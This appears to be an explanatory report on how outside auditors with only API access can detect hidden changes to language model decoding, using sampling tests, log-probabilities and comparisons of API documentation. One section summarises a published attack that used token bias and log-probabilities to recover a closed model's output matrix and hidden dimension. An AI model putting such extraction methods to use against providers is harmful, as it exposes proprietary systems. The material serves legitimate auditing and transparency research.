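# Can outsiders with only API access see how a language model's output is sampled, altered and filtered?

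## What is the decoding layer, and what reaches an outside observer?

A large language model is a program that takes some text and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words, digits and symbols. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A higher logit means that the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next. Other software then uses the logits to choose a token, repeats this until the answer is complete, and determines whether to send the answer.

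Most people who use these models never run that software. They send prompts through an application programming interface (API) to a provider, the company that runs the model, whether or not it also trained the model. The decoding layer is everything the provider runs between the logits and the returned text. Customers have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), the provider's code or its internal logs.

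### From prompt to response

A customer might send the prompt "The capital of Australia is". The provider may first add its own instructions, called a system prompt, which the customer does not see. The model returns one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the decoding layer then processes these logits. The steps below follow the order in the documentation of vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models. The order matters, and a closed provider may use a different one.

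Logit processors come first. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* page describes them as code that modifies the next-token logits at every decoding step. In vLLM the engine applies a list of allowed tokens, a list of banned words, any additive bias, and then penalties on tokens that have already appeared. A ban sets a logit to minus infinity, which later becomes a probability of exactly zero. A bias adds a constant bᵢ to the logit zᵢ of token i:

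zᵢ′ = zᵢ + bᵢ

According to OpenAI's *Completions* reference page, customers can set such a bias themselves, from −100 to 100, and values at the two ends should ban a token or force its selection. The arithmetic also allows a provider to add its own bias.

Temperature comes next. It is a positive number T that divides every logit before the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

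P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Engineers call this limit greedy decoding.

Truncation then removes unlikely tokens altogether. Write S for the set of tokens that survive and P(S) for their total probability. The sampler rescales the survivors so that they sum to 1:

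P′(i) = P(i) / P(S) if i is in S, and 0 otherwise

Top-k sampling puts the k most probable tokens into S. Top-p sampling uses the smallest set of tokens for which P(S) ≥ p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed it under the name nucleus sampling. Top-k keeps the same number of candidates at every step, while top-p keeps fewer when the model is confident and more when many continuations are reasonable.

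The sampler then draws one token at random according to the remaining probabilities, which is the first step that involves chance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that most current engines use the Gumbel-Max trick, which adds random Gumbel noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, so anyone with the seed and the exact logits could repeat the draw. The engine appends the token to the text, the model computes new logits, and the process repeats.

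A post-hoc filter may check the finished or partly finished answer and block, cut or replace it, or reroute the request. The API then returns whatever remains. On OpenAI's *Chat* reference page, the response consists of the text, a reason for stopping, a model name, token counts and a few other fields, with log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) on request. It has no field for logit processors that the provider applied on its own initiative.

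### Three tokens, worked through

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the first row below. The other rows change one setting at a time.

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no other change | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
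| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Top-k of 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Bias of −1 on A | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |

Halving the temperature doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, which raises A's probability and lowers B's and C's. The top-k and top-p rows match because A and B together hold 0.910 of the probability, which passes the threshold of 0.9. Nobody could tell these two settings apart on this prompt, however many answers they collected. The bias removes A's lead over B. It also raises C's probability, even though C's logit is unchanged, because the three probabilities must sum to 1.

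The order of operations can change the result even when the settings match. With a temperature of 0.5 and top-p of 0.85, vLLM applies temperature first, which raises A's probability to 0.867. A then passes the threshold alone and becomes the only possible output. The sampling algorithm that Karvonen and colleagues describe truncates first, when A's probability is 0.665, so B must also be kept to reach 0.85. Temperature then gives A 0.881 and B 0.119. Two services could accurately publish the same settings for the same model, yet one would return B in about one of every eight requests and the other never would. The order doesn't matter for top-k, because temperature leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the usual way to combine temperature and top-k, which is to divide the logits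 by the temperature, set all but the top k to minus infinity, then apply softmax.

### Why a provider intervenes

Readable text requires some intervention by the decoder. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue a story about unicorns in the Andes. When the decoder searched for the most probable continuation, the output kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. When it sampled from the full distribution, the output was nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They attributed the nonsense to tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together received too much probability, and proposed top-p sampling to exclude them. Repetition penalties are also used to improve quality. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that one model developer's own endpoint (the address at which an API serves a model) applies a presence penalty of about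 1.5, which lowers the score of any token already in the text.

Speed is another motive. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), covers speculative decoding, in which a procedure that uses less compute drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. This shortens the wait for an answer. The survey also describes decoding for safety. One family of methods combines two sets of logits, z⁺ from a source that represents wanted text and z⁻ from a source that represents unwanted text, and samples from softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), where α sets the strength of the adjustment. A token becomes more likely if its logit is high in z⁺ and low in z⁻. Researchers have used this to make output less toxic.

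Customers who feed the output to other software need a strict format, which a provider can enforce with grammar-constrained decoding. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes this as restricting the vocabulary at each step to tokens that keep the text valid under a schema. A provider may also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets it recognise its text later. And the law may require it to keep certain material out of its answers, such as a copyrighted passage or a name that a court has ordered it to suppress. Banning tokens or filtering the finished text is an obvious way to comply.

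Providers also have commercial reasons to hide interventions, since competitors could learn from details of the generation process, so a hidden intervention is not evidence of misconduct. It becomes a problem when someone relies on the output being unaltered. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that HELM, a public benchmark, evaluates models through third-party APIs. If such an API watermarks its text without disclosing it, or implements a sampling parameter incorrectly, the published score describes the service rather than the model people think it describes.

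### Who sees what

An ordinary user sees the answer, the fields that come with it and the bill. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a textbook case of asymmetric information, since the provider observes the whole generation process and the user sees only the output the provider reports. The user even has to trust the provider's token count. A model may produce "Damascus" as two tokens, and a provider that charges per token could report four without changing the text. Users see even less of the process with reasoning models, because providers such as OpenAI hide the intermediate reasoning tokens and still bill for them, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes.

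An independent auditor usually has the same API access as an ordinary user, but chooses prompts deliberately, repeats them many times, records the dates and, where possible, compares the results with a reference, meaning a trusted copy or an earlier record of the model's behaviour. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run the reference on a private machine at little expense. Gao and colleagues paid less than a dollar per audit, and an *API-TAIL* audit of 200 requests required under 16 US cents in API charges and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. For a closed model, the only reference is the past behaviour of the same API. Comparing against it can show that the service has changed since an earlier date, but not that the service was faithful to the underlying model on that date.

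A regulator that only sends queries sees what an auditor sees, though it may also have legal powers to demand records. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neither users nor regulators had a rigorous way to find out how an API had modified a model's distribution, or whether it was changing over time.

### Disclosed, detectable, attributable

An intervention is *disclosed* if the provider says that it happens. For example, when OpenAI's API returns the stop reason "content_filter", the company tells the customer that its filters withheld some content.

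A change is *detectable* if an outsider can show that the output differs from a reference. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of text from the weights Meta had released. They needed no disclosure from the providers to find the difference, but they could not tell from the test what caused it. A provider might have stored the weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantization), added a watermark, or made an error in the sampler.

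An effect is *attributable* to decoding if an outsider can show that decoding caused it, rather than the model. Suppose an API returns log-probabilities computed from the raw logits, as vLLM does by default. For one prompt, it returns −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 for three possible next tokens, which correspond to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The auditor sends the prompt 100 times at temperature 1, and the third token never appears. Plain sampling would give that result in only about one of every 12,500 sets of 100 requests. The auditor can therefore infer that a step after the model removed the token, provided that the API reports the log-probabilities accurately and the 100 answers were independent draws.

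Without such help, an auditor who sees only the chosen tokens can collect a million answers to the same prompt and still not know whether the provider changed the weights or the sampler. A model whose own logits were 1, 1 and 0 would produce exactly the last row of the table with no bias. Likewise, logits of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 0.5.

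In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked an early version of ChatGPT to report the roll of a twenty-sided die, and it only ever returned 14 of the 20 numbers. Truncation is a natural explanation, and they thought it the likely one where a prompt is known to produce a near-uniform distribution. They also noted that the model may not assign the numbers equal probability, or the service may return cached answers. Or the service may route requests at random among several servers, each with a different model that always gives one particular answer, and the combined output would look like top-k sampling.

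The provider can see much more of the decoding layer than an outside observer can. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Users could see the stray characters. Anthropic, which had the deployment records, traced them to a performance optimisation that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, and rolled the change back.

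### What a test adds to a single answer

Suppose a service advertises temperature 1, but an auditor suspects that it runs at 0.5. The auditor sends the three-token prompt once and gets A. The probability of A is 66.5 percent at temperature 1 and 86.7 percent at 0.5, so this answer barely favours either setting. Getting C would favour temperature 1, but C also appears in 1.6 percent of answers at 0.5. A single answer is decisive only if it is impossible under one of the hypotheses. For example, one C is enough to refute a top-k of 2, provided that the auditor has the right logits. Answers can vary even with randomness turned off, because small rounding differences in the logits can change which token ranks first when the top candidates are close. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one input, run 1,000 times through the same engine under greedy decoding, produced 80 different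 outputs.

A statistical test turns many answers into a decision. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, here that the service samples at temperature 1, chooses a quantity to compute from the answers, and fixes in advance the threshold for rejecting the null. The test's false positive rate is how often it flags a service that does sample at temperature 1, and its power is how often it flags one that doesn't. If the auditor collects one answer and flags the service if it is A, the false positive rate is 66.5 percent, which makes the test useless. If the auditor collects ten answers and flags the service only if all ten are A, the false positive rate falls to 1.7 percent, but power is just 24 percent. With 100 answers and a flag if 75 or more are A, the false positive rate is about 4 percent and power is above 99 percent.

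Real text is harder to test because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, so an auditor may never see the same one twice. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how similar answers were, position by position, within each sample and between the API and the reference. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a 5 percent false positive rate, their test had a median power of 77.4 percent in simulations against quantized and watermarked models. At that false positive rate, 31 honest endpoints would yield one or two flags by luck, so chance alone is a poor explanation for 11 flags.

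Rejecting the null hypothesis does not identify the cause. Karvonen and colleagues define theirs as the provider having followed a stated specification, up to harmless numerical noise, so the alternative includes the wrong weights, incorrect quantization, a different temperature and a different top-p.

What the auditor counts as honest also matters. *API-TAIL* notes that honest providers differ in temperature, cutoffs, penalties and system prompts, usually without documenting them. A test calibrated to one exact configuration may flag providers for ordinary choices, but allowing for the whole range of those choices requires a higher threshold, which reduces the test's power. The preprint looks for providers that secretly answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model, which is a change of model and not of decoding, but the trade-off is general. It calibrated two earlier tests to the full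 range, including an adaptation of the test by Gao and colleagues, and neither had any power against a 10 percent substitution at 200 requests. It reports that its own method did much better, flagging each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time and reaching power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 substitution settings.

The exceptions among those 16 show that a pass can be weak evidence against substitution. Under the providers' default settings, the method's power to detect one substitute, an older model of the same family, was 0.69 when a third party served it and zero when the model's own developer did.

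## What do current APIs disclose about decoding, and what do log-probabilities add?

Documentation is the easiest evidence to obtain about a decoding layer. It lists the settings customers can change and the information the API returns with the text. An auditor can use these settings to measure the logits by changing one and comparing the outputs.

An auditor can use token bias to measure the gap between two logits without log-probabilities. In the three-token example, A's logit is 1 higher than B's. An auditor who doesn't know this can lower A's bias step by step until A and B come back equally often, which happens at a bias of −1. If the service adds the bias before dividing by temperature, the result is the same at every temperature, because equal logits stay equal when divided by the same number.

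### The documented controls in November 2026

OpenAI offers two interfaces for generating text. Chat Completions is older, and OpenAI recommends Responses for new projects. The OpenAI columns below come from OpenAI's reference pages *Create chat completion* and *Create a model response*. The Anthropic column combines the company's release notes and guides with its Ruby library's *Class* reference page, which lists request parameters.

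| Control | OpenAI Chat Completions | OpenAI Responses | Anthropic, models after Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Error for a non-default value on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Top-p | Yes | Yes | Error for a non-default value on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Top-k | No | No | Error for a non-default value on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
| Seed | Deprecated, best effort only | No | No |
| Token bias | −100 to 100 | No | No |
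| Log-probabilities | Up to 20 tokens per position | Up to 20 tokens per position | No |
| Reasoning text | Hidden, with a token count | Summary on request | Summary on request |

Open-weight models are different because anyone can run them. An auditor who runs Llama 3 in vLLM controls every setting in the table and sees every token, including any reasoning. A company that hosts the same model can choose to offer its customers all of these controls or only some.

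The seed row records a loss for auditors, because OpenAI has deprecated both the seed and the "system fingerprint", a response field that identifies the backend configuration. Repeating a request with the same seed should return the same answer, though OpenAI only ever promised a best effort. If the answers changed, a customer could check the fingerprint to see whether OpenAI had changed the backend.

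The OpenAI columns describe the interface, but a particular model may accept fewer parameters. OpenAI warns that parameter support varies, especially among newer reasoning models (models that generate intermediate text before they answer), and refers readers to its reasoning guide for the current list of unsupported parameters. The guide contained no such list in November 2026.

Other companies and users have supplied some of the missing information. In mid-2025 Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, listed temperature, top-p, log-probabilities and token bias among the parameters that reasoning models did not support. NVIDIA's *openai reasoning* page, which documents code for preparing requests to these models, describes more variation, with most models rejecting temperature but some accepting top-p.

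Support for log-probabilities also seems to vary by model. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quoted an error message that reasoning models do not support them, yet GPT-5.1 returned some. One user found that GPT-5.1 accepted a request for the top log-probabilities but returned them only if the request also set a second option. An auditor therefore can't assume that the service acted on every field in a successful request.

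A user in another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, wrote that more reasoning models accept temperature and top-p when the customer turns reasoning off. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn it off. If reasoning must still be off to change the temperature, customers cannot change it for those three models. This is an inference from one forum post, and OpenAI's pages neither confirm it nor rule it out.

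Hidden reasoning creates a further problem because the probability of the first visible word depends on all the reasoning tokens before it. Without those tokens, even an auditor with a perfect copy of the model could not recompute that probability. A summary cannot replace them because it is different text. OpenAI states that it does not expose the raw tokens, and it returns a summary only to customers who ask. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model always reasons before answering and by default returns its reasoning as an empty field. Anthropic's *migration guide* describes a display setting that customers can use to request a readable summary.

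The documentation also omits some facts an auditor would need to make an exact prediction. OpenAI's two pages give a range for temperature but no default value, and don't specify whether the service applies temperature before top-p or after. That order can determine whether a token is possible, as the earlier example showed.

A setting shown in the response may not be the one that was used. OpenAI lets customers change the amount of reasoning partway through a conversation, but the response still shows the original setting after the change.

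### How Anthropic removed the sampling settings

Anthropic withdrew its sampling controls in two steps. In the first, it told customers using Claude Opus 4.1 to set either temperature or top-p, but not both (*Release Notes*, 5 August 2025). The same rule applied to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that autumn. Anthropic described it to users of Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a breaking change, meaning that previously working code would fail.

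Auditors lost little from this step because they could still test each setting separately. The rule also meant they no longer had to work out which setting the service applied first.

The second step came with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. A request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than its default fails with error 400, the standard code for an invalid request. Anthropic confirmed the same behaviour for Opus 4.8. In October 2026 Anthropic warned in its *Release notes* that all three settings can cause the error on Haiku 5.5. Sonnet 4.6 still accepted them in November.

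These notices don't give reasons for the rules, but one possible motive is watermarking. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act. On 3 November, Anthropic extended the watermark to three older models, although text from one of them, Sonnet 4.6, might not carry it if the customer had changed a sampling setting. If a model rejects such changes, its text can't lose the watermark in this way.

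This is a weak case because Anthropic restricted Opus 4.1 a year before it announced the watermark and Opus 4.7 about four months before, and its explanation of the watermark does not mention sampling settings. Published sources don't show whether Anthropic had the law in mind all along or wanted to prevent settings that made its newer models perform badly.

Because of the second step, an auditor of Opus 4.7 cannot lower the temperature to reduce random variation between answers, so detecting a small change in the model takes more requests. The auditor also cannot compare answers at high and low temperatures to check whether they change as the formula predicts. That comparison is still possible on Sonnet 4.6, but it has become harder to interpret because moving away from the default temperature may also switch off the watermark, and either change could explain a difference between the answers.

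Fixed settings do help auditors in one respect, because if every customer gets the same sampler, the auditor has to allow for only one honest configuration. *API-TAIL* lost power because it had to allow for a wide range of them. Without the provider's own figures, though, the auditor would have to learn the configuration from past outputs, which may already include the intervention in question.

### Settings that disappear on the way

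Many customers reach a model through an intermediary, a service or piece of software that forwards their requests to the provider. One such service, OpenRouter, offers a single API for models from many companies. Its account of the sampling settings for Opus 4.7 differs from Anthropic's. According to OpenRouter's guide, a request that includes temperature, top-p or top-k still succeeds, but the settings are "silently ignored". OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* repeats this for Sonnet 5 and includes a sample request in which a temperature of 0.5, a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50 have no effect.

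Both accounts can be true if OpenRouter deletes the settings before it forwards the request. A bug in the code editor Cursor supports this explanation. Cursor kept sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 through Amazon Bedrock, and a user reported that the model had stopped working. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor's staff confirmed that the model no longer accepted the parameter. So the setting caused a visible failure on one route to the model and no visible effect on another.

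This can also happen outside OpenRouter. The NVIDIA code mentioned above, part of the NeMo Guardrails toolkit for adding safety checks to applications, removes the temperature setting from requests to OpenAI's reasoning models before sending them.

Intermediaries presumably drop settings to keep old programs running, but this also produces false records. If a researcher evaluates Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter with the temperature set to 0 and publishes that setting, the record is wrong because the answers came from the default settings. Another researcher who tries to repeat the work through Anthropic's own API gets an error. The provider and the model are both working normally, but an auditor who compared the two routes and found different distributions might conclude that one of them was altering the output.

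Intermediaries also change what a setting does. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its "reasoning effort" setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Since then it has translated the setting into Anthropic's equivalent. Identical requests sent on 21 June and 23 June could therefore have received answers produced with different amounts of reasoning. To attribute a change to a provider, an auditor needs to send requests directly to that provider or have a log of what the intermediary forwarded.

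A caller can check whether an intermediary has dropped a setting by choosing a value that has an extreme effect. With a top-k of 1, the three-token prompt should return A every time, so a single B or C shows that the setting was dropped, except in rare cases where rounding changes which token ranks first. If the setting was dropped, ten answers in a row will all be A only 1.7 percent of the time.

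### Log-probabilities before and after the logit processors

Log-probabilities are more informative than any setting, provided the auditor knows at which stage of decoding the service computed them. A service can compute *raw* log-probabilities directly from the model's logits, or *processed* ones after applying biases, temperature and truncation. The operator of a vLLM server chooses between them with the `logprobs_mode` option. The default returns raw values, and another mode returns values that reflect all logit processors, temperature, top-k and top-p. The customer cannot tell from the field's name which mode the operator chose.

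Suppose a service advertises temperature 1 with no truncation but secretly applies a top-k of 2. For tokens A, B and C, the raw log-probabilities correspond to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, but the actual draws follow 0.731, 0.269 and 0. An auditor can detect this mismatch by counting how often each token appears. Processed log-probabilities would match the draws, so the same comparison would show no mismatch.

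The processed report still shows truncation, because C has zero probability or is missing from the list. A hidden bias is harder to see, because an unbiased model with different logits could produce the same processed values. Processed log-probabilities accurately describe the sampling distribution, but they don't show how much of it came from the model.

OpenAI's reference pages mention that the API may return log-probabilities for fewer tokens than the customer requested, but don't explain when. They also don't specify whether the log-probabilities are raw or processed. An auditor can partly answer this second question by sending two requests to a model that supports both log-probabilities and logit bias. The first request applies no bias, and the second adds a large bias to one of the tokens listed in the first response. If that token's reported log-probability doesn't change, the API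 computes log-probabilities before it applies the customer's bias. This result doesn't extend to a bias added by the provider, which could be applied earlier.

### Checking the report against the draws

The simplest consistency test is the one from the previous section. If a service reports a token at probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent draws is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Checking a single rare token takes many more draws than checking a likelier one. If tokens are sampled at their reported probabilities, an auditor needs 49 draws to bring the chance of never seeing a token reported at 0.090 below 1 percent, and 4,603 draws for a token reported at 0.001.

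An auditor who checks many tokens must set a stricter threshold. Checking 20 tokens on each of 50 prompts makes 1,000 comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent, the auditor can flag a missing token only if the probability of its being missing by chance is at most 5 in 100,000. A token reported at 0.090 has about an 8 in 100,000 chance of being missing from 100 draws, which narrowly fails that test. The auditor would need 106 draws to meet it.

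Missing tokens point to a ban or to truncation. Frequencies can separate other causes if the log-probabilities are raw. Write ℓ for a token's reported log-probability and f for its share of the draws. If the service changes nothing except the temperature, then for any two tokens i and j

ln(fᵢ / fⱼ) = (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ) / T

In the example, the reported gap from A to B is 1 and the gap from B to C is also 1. At a hidden temperature of 0.5, both gaps in the draws double to 2. Under a hidden bias of −1 on A, the first gap falls to 0 and the second stays at 1, which no single temperature could produce. Three tokens are enough to tell a changed temperature from this bias, but the auditor needs many draws. With 1,000 draws at temperature 0.5, C would appear only about 16 times, and the estimate of the second gap could easily be off by 0.5.

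Comparing the reported log-probabilities with the sampled answers brings an auditor much closer to finding the cause of a discrepancy than text alone can. If both came from the same pass through the model, a difference in weights cannot explain a conflict between them. The cause must then be the sampling, the reporting, or a later filter that removed some of the answers.

The auditor can use one long answer from a single request instead of repeating a prompt hundreds of times, because the API reports probabilities for the draw at every position. Suppose it lists the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and all other tokens together have an average probability of 2 percent. A 1,000-token answer should then contain about 20 tokens from outside the lists. Under plain sampling, the chance that it contains none is at most 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. With a hidden top-k of 20 or less,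 it would always contain none.

The same method works when the context differs between requests, as it would if a reasoning model returned log-probabilities after a different stretch of hidden reasoning each time. The auditor calculates (1 − p) from the probability reported in each response and multiplies the results. If a token's reported probability is 0.15 in 50 responses and 0.03 in another 50, the chance that it never appears is about 6 in 100,000.

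These calculations assume that each draw uses fresh randomness, which may not be true if the output is watermarked. Anthropic's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method, uses a secret key and the few preceding words to choose the next word. Averaged over many contexts, the words keep their normal probabilities. But if an auditor sends one prompt 100 times, the preceding words stay the same, and so does the part of the randomness that depends on them. A token with a reported probability of 0.090 could then be absent from all 100 answers even without truncation.

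Anthropic returns no log-probabilities, so nobody can run this test on Claude, but the problem would affect any service that combined the two features. The test on a single long answer is less vulnerable because the preceding words change at nearly every position. An auditor who finds a missing token by repetition should vary the words just before it and count again.

### The low-dimensional structure of logits

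Log-probabilities can also carry information about the model's internal structure. At each step a language model summarises the text so far in a hidden state h, a list of d numbers. It multiplies h by an output matrix W, with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, to produce the logits:

z = Wh

The smallest Llama 3 model has a hidden dimension d of 4,096 and a vocabulary size V of 128,256. It computes all 128,256 logits from just 4,096 numbers. However many prompts someone sends, the lists of logits all lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions.

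Two groups used this fact to learn about closed models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole output matrices of two small OpenAI models for under $20, up to symmetries that leave the logits unchanged, and confirmed that the models' hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that the hidden state of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then OpenAI's main commercial model, had about 4,096 dimensions. They proposed that customers use the subspace as a signature to identify a model or notice an update.

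Neither group had direct access to full lists of logits, since the API returned log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. Token bias provided the way around that. Adding a large bias B to an unlikely token i pushes it into the list. If an unbiased token r is also there, subtraction recovers the original gap between their logits:

zᵢ − zᵣ = (ℓᵢ − ℓᵣ) − B

Repeating this for other tokens fills in the rest. The researchers then stacked the results from many prompts and counted the independent dimensions. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack to them. OpenAI stopped letting a customer's token bias affect the returned log-probabilities, which closed this route.

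The argument below uses the definitions above to derive what the structure would reveal about decoding if an auditor could still measure it. Neither paper's findings depend on this argument. It assumes processed log-probabilities, because raw ones would contain no trace of the decoding layer.

A hidden temperature leaves the subspace unchanged. Dividing the logits by T gives Wh / T, which equals W(h / T), still a combination of the columns of W. A model whose output matrix was W / T from the start would behave identically, so no set of prompts can distinguish the two models.

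A constant token bias b adds the same vector to every list of logits, giving Wh + b. Subtracting one prompt's logits from another's cancels b and leaves W(h₁ − h₂), which lies in the original subspace. The shift remains visible as an extra offset, but a model could have the same offset built into its output layer. An outsider without the weights therefore cannot tell whether the offset comes from the model or from a bias added during decoding.

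A bias that depends on the context does not cancel. Some watermarks work this way, favouring one group of tokens after one word and a different group after another. The difference between two prompts is now

W(h₁ − h₂) + b₁ − b₂

and b₁ − b₂ will usually point outside the subspace, because a subspace of 4,096 dimensions leaves out almost all the directions available among 128,256 tokens. Each additional independent bias can add one more dimension. An auditor would see the number of dimensions go on rising with the number of prompts when it should have levelled off.

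For example, a model with one hidden dimension, h, could have logits of 2h, h and 0 for A, B and C. The table gives the gaps from C to A and from C to B, in that order, for three prompts where h is 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

| Hidden change | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | On one straight line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (4, 2) | (6, 3) | Yes |
| Temperature 0.5 | (4, 2) | (8, 4) | (12, 6) | Yes, the same line |
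| Bias of −1 on A, every prompt | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (5, 3) | Yes, a parallel line |
| Bias of −1 on A, first and third prompts only | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (5, 3) | No |

Two points always lie on a line, so an auditor needs a third prompt to detect the last case. For the same reason, auditing a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions would take more than 4,096 prompts.

Some context-dependent changes would go undetected even then. If the provider adds a vector v to the hidden state h before the multiplication, the logits become W(h + v) and stay in the subspace whatever v is. A bias that switches between only two patterns adds a single dimension to the differences, which an auditor who doesn't know the hidden state's true size could mistake for part of the model. False alarms are also possible, because a service that routes requests between two models with different output matrices would show more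 dimensions than either model has, even if it didn't intervene in decoding.

The number of requests is a larger obstacle. If an API returned 20 log-probabilities at a time and let token bias affect them, each request would give the logits of 19 new tokens relative to a common one. Measuring about 4,100 tokens on each of 4,100 prompts would then take nearly 900,000 requests.

Without that use of token bias, sending more requests doesn't help. Each prompt gives 19 gaps between logits but adds a new hidden state with 4,096 unknown numbers, and some hidden state will almost always fit any 19 gaps. An auditor who has only the top 20 log-probabilities can still compare them with the sampled tokens, but cannot use the subspace to look for a hidden bias in a closed model.

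## Can sampling settings be recovered from text alone?

Anthropic returns no log-probabilities and OpenAI returns them for only some models, so an auditor often has only the text. In 2023 two research groups showed that an auditor who already knows a lot about the model can still learn a good deal about the sampler from text.

### Counting answers to find k

The method of Ippolito and colleagues starts with a prompt that has many roughly equally likely answers, such as a request for a random capital letter. The auditor sends the prompt repeatedly and records the first token of each answer. If the service uses a top-k of 10, only ten different letters can come back. The number of distinct letters is therefore a lower bound on k, and it reaches k if the auditor sends enough requests.

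Working out how many requests are enough is known as the coupon collector's problem, after a person who buys packets with one random card in each and wants the full set. Suppose k answers are equally likely. Early draws nearly always produce a new one, but when a single answer is missing, each draw finds it with probability 1/k, so that last wait averages k draws. Adding up all the waits gives an average of

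k(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

draws, which is 72 for k = 20 and 171 for k = 40. An auditor who wants to be fairly sure of the full set needs more. The chance that any of the k answers is still missing after n draws is at most k·e^(−n/k), and setting n = 2k ln k reduces this to 1/k. For k = 40, that means 295 draws and at most a 2.5 percent chance of an undercount.

With real prompts, the possible answers are not equally likely. Ippolito and colleagues assume only that the rarest of the k answers that survive truncation has a probability of at least 1/(ck), where c measures the unevenness. The number of draws needed is then 2ck ln(ck). If the rarest of 40 answers has one-fifth of the probability it would have under an even split, the requirement rises from 295 draws to about 2,120.

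Good prompts were hard to find. For example, when a list of random digits happened to end in 2, 4, 6, 8 was by far the models' most likely continuation. The researchers settled on a list of random nouns and a list of random adverbs, which have 8,432 and 504 possible one-token answers. Their algorithm sends each prompt 100 times, counts the distinct answers, and repeats until the two prompts' counts agree and every answer has appeared at least twice. If that hasn't happened after 3,200 draws per prompt, it returns the average of the two counts.

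The test of k estimation used four open models released between 2019 and 2023, with 100 simulated services per model and k chosen at random from 1 to 500. The reported average error was between 0.9 and 2.3, depending on the model, and between 71 and 81 percent of estimates were within 5 of the true k. These figures are inconsistent if the average is a mean absolute error. For GPT-2 XL, the average is 0.9, but 20 percent of estimates missed by more than 5, which alone would bring the mean to at least 1.2. Perhaps overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in the average. Accuracy fell when k was above 300.

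### Estimating p, and telling it from k

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely answers whose total probability reaches p, so recovering p also requires an estimate of each answer's probability. Suppose a reference gives five answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, and only the first three ever appear. The first two total 0.65, which must be less than p, and the third brings the total to 0.80, so p is above 0.65 and at most 0.80. Ippolito and colleagues take the upper end of such a range for each of two prompts and average the two values. One prompt asks for a month and the other for a date in March, and each is sampled 3,000 times.

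The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the reference model. The table gives the share of estimates within 0.05 of the true p for two reference models. GPT-3 Davinci was OpenAI's largest model in 2020.

| Model behind the service | GPT-2 Base as reference | GPT-3 Davinci as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 7% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 23% | 51% |
| BLOOM 3B | 77% | 7% |
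| Pythia 2.7B | 88% | 7% |

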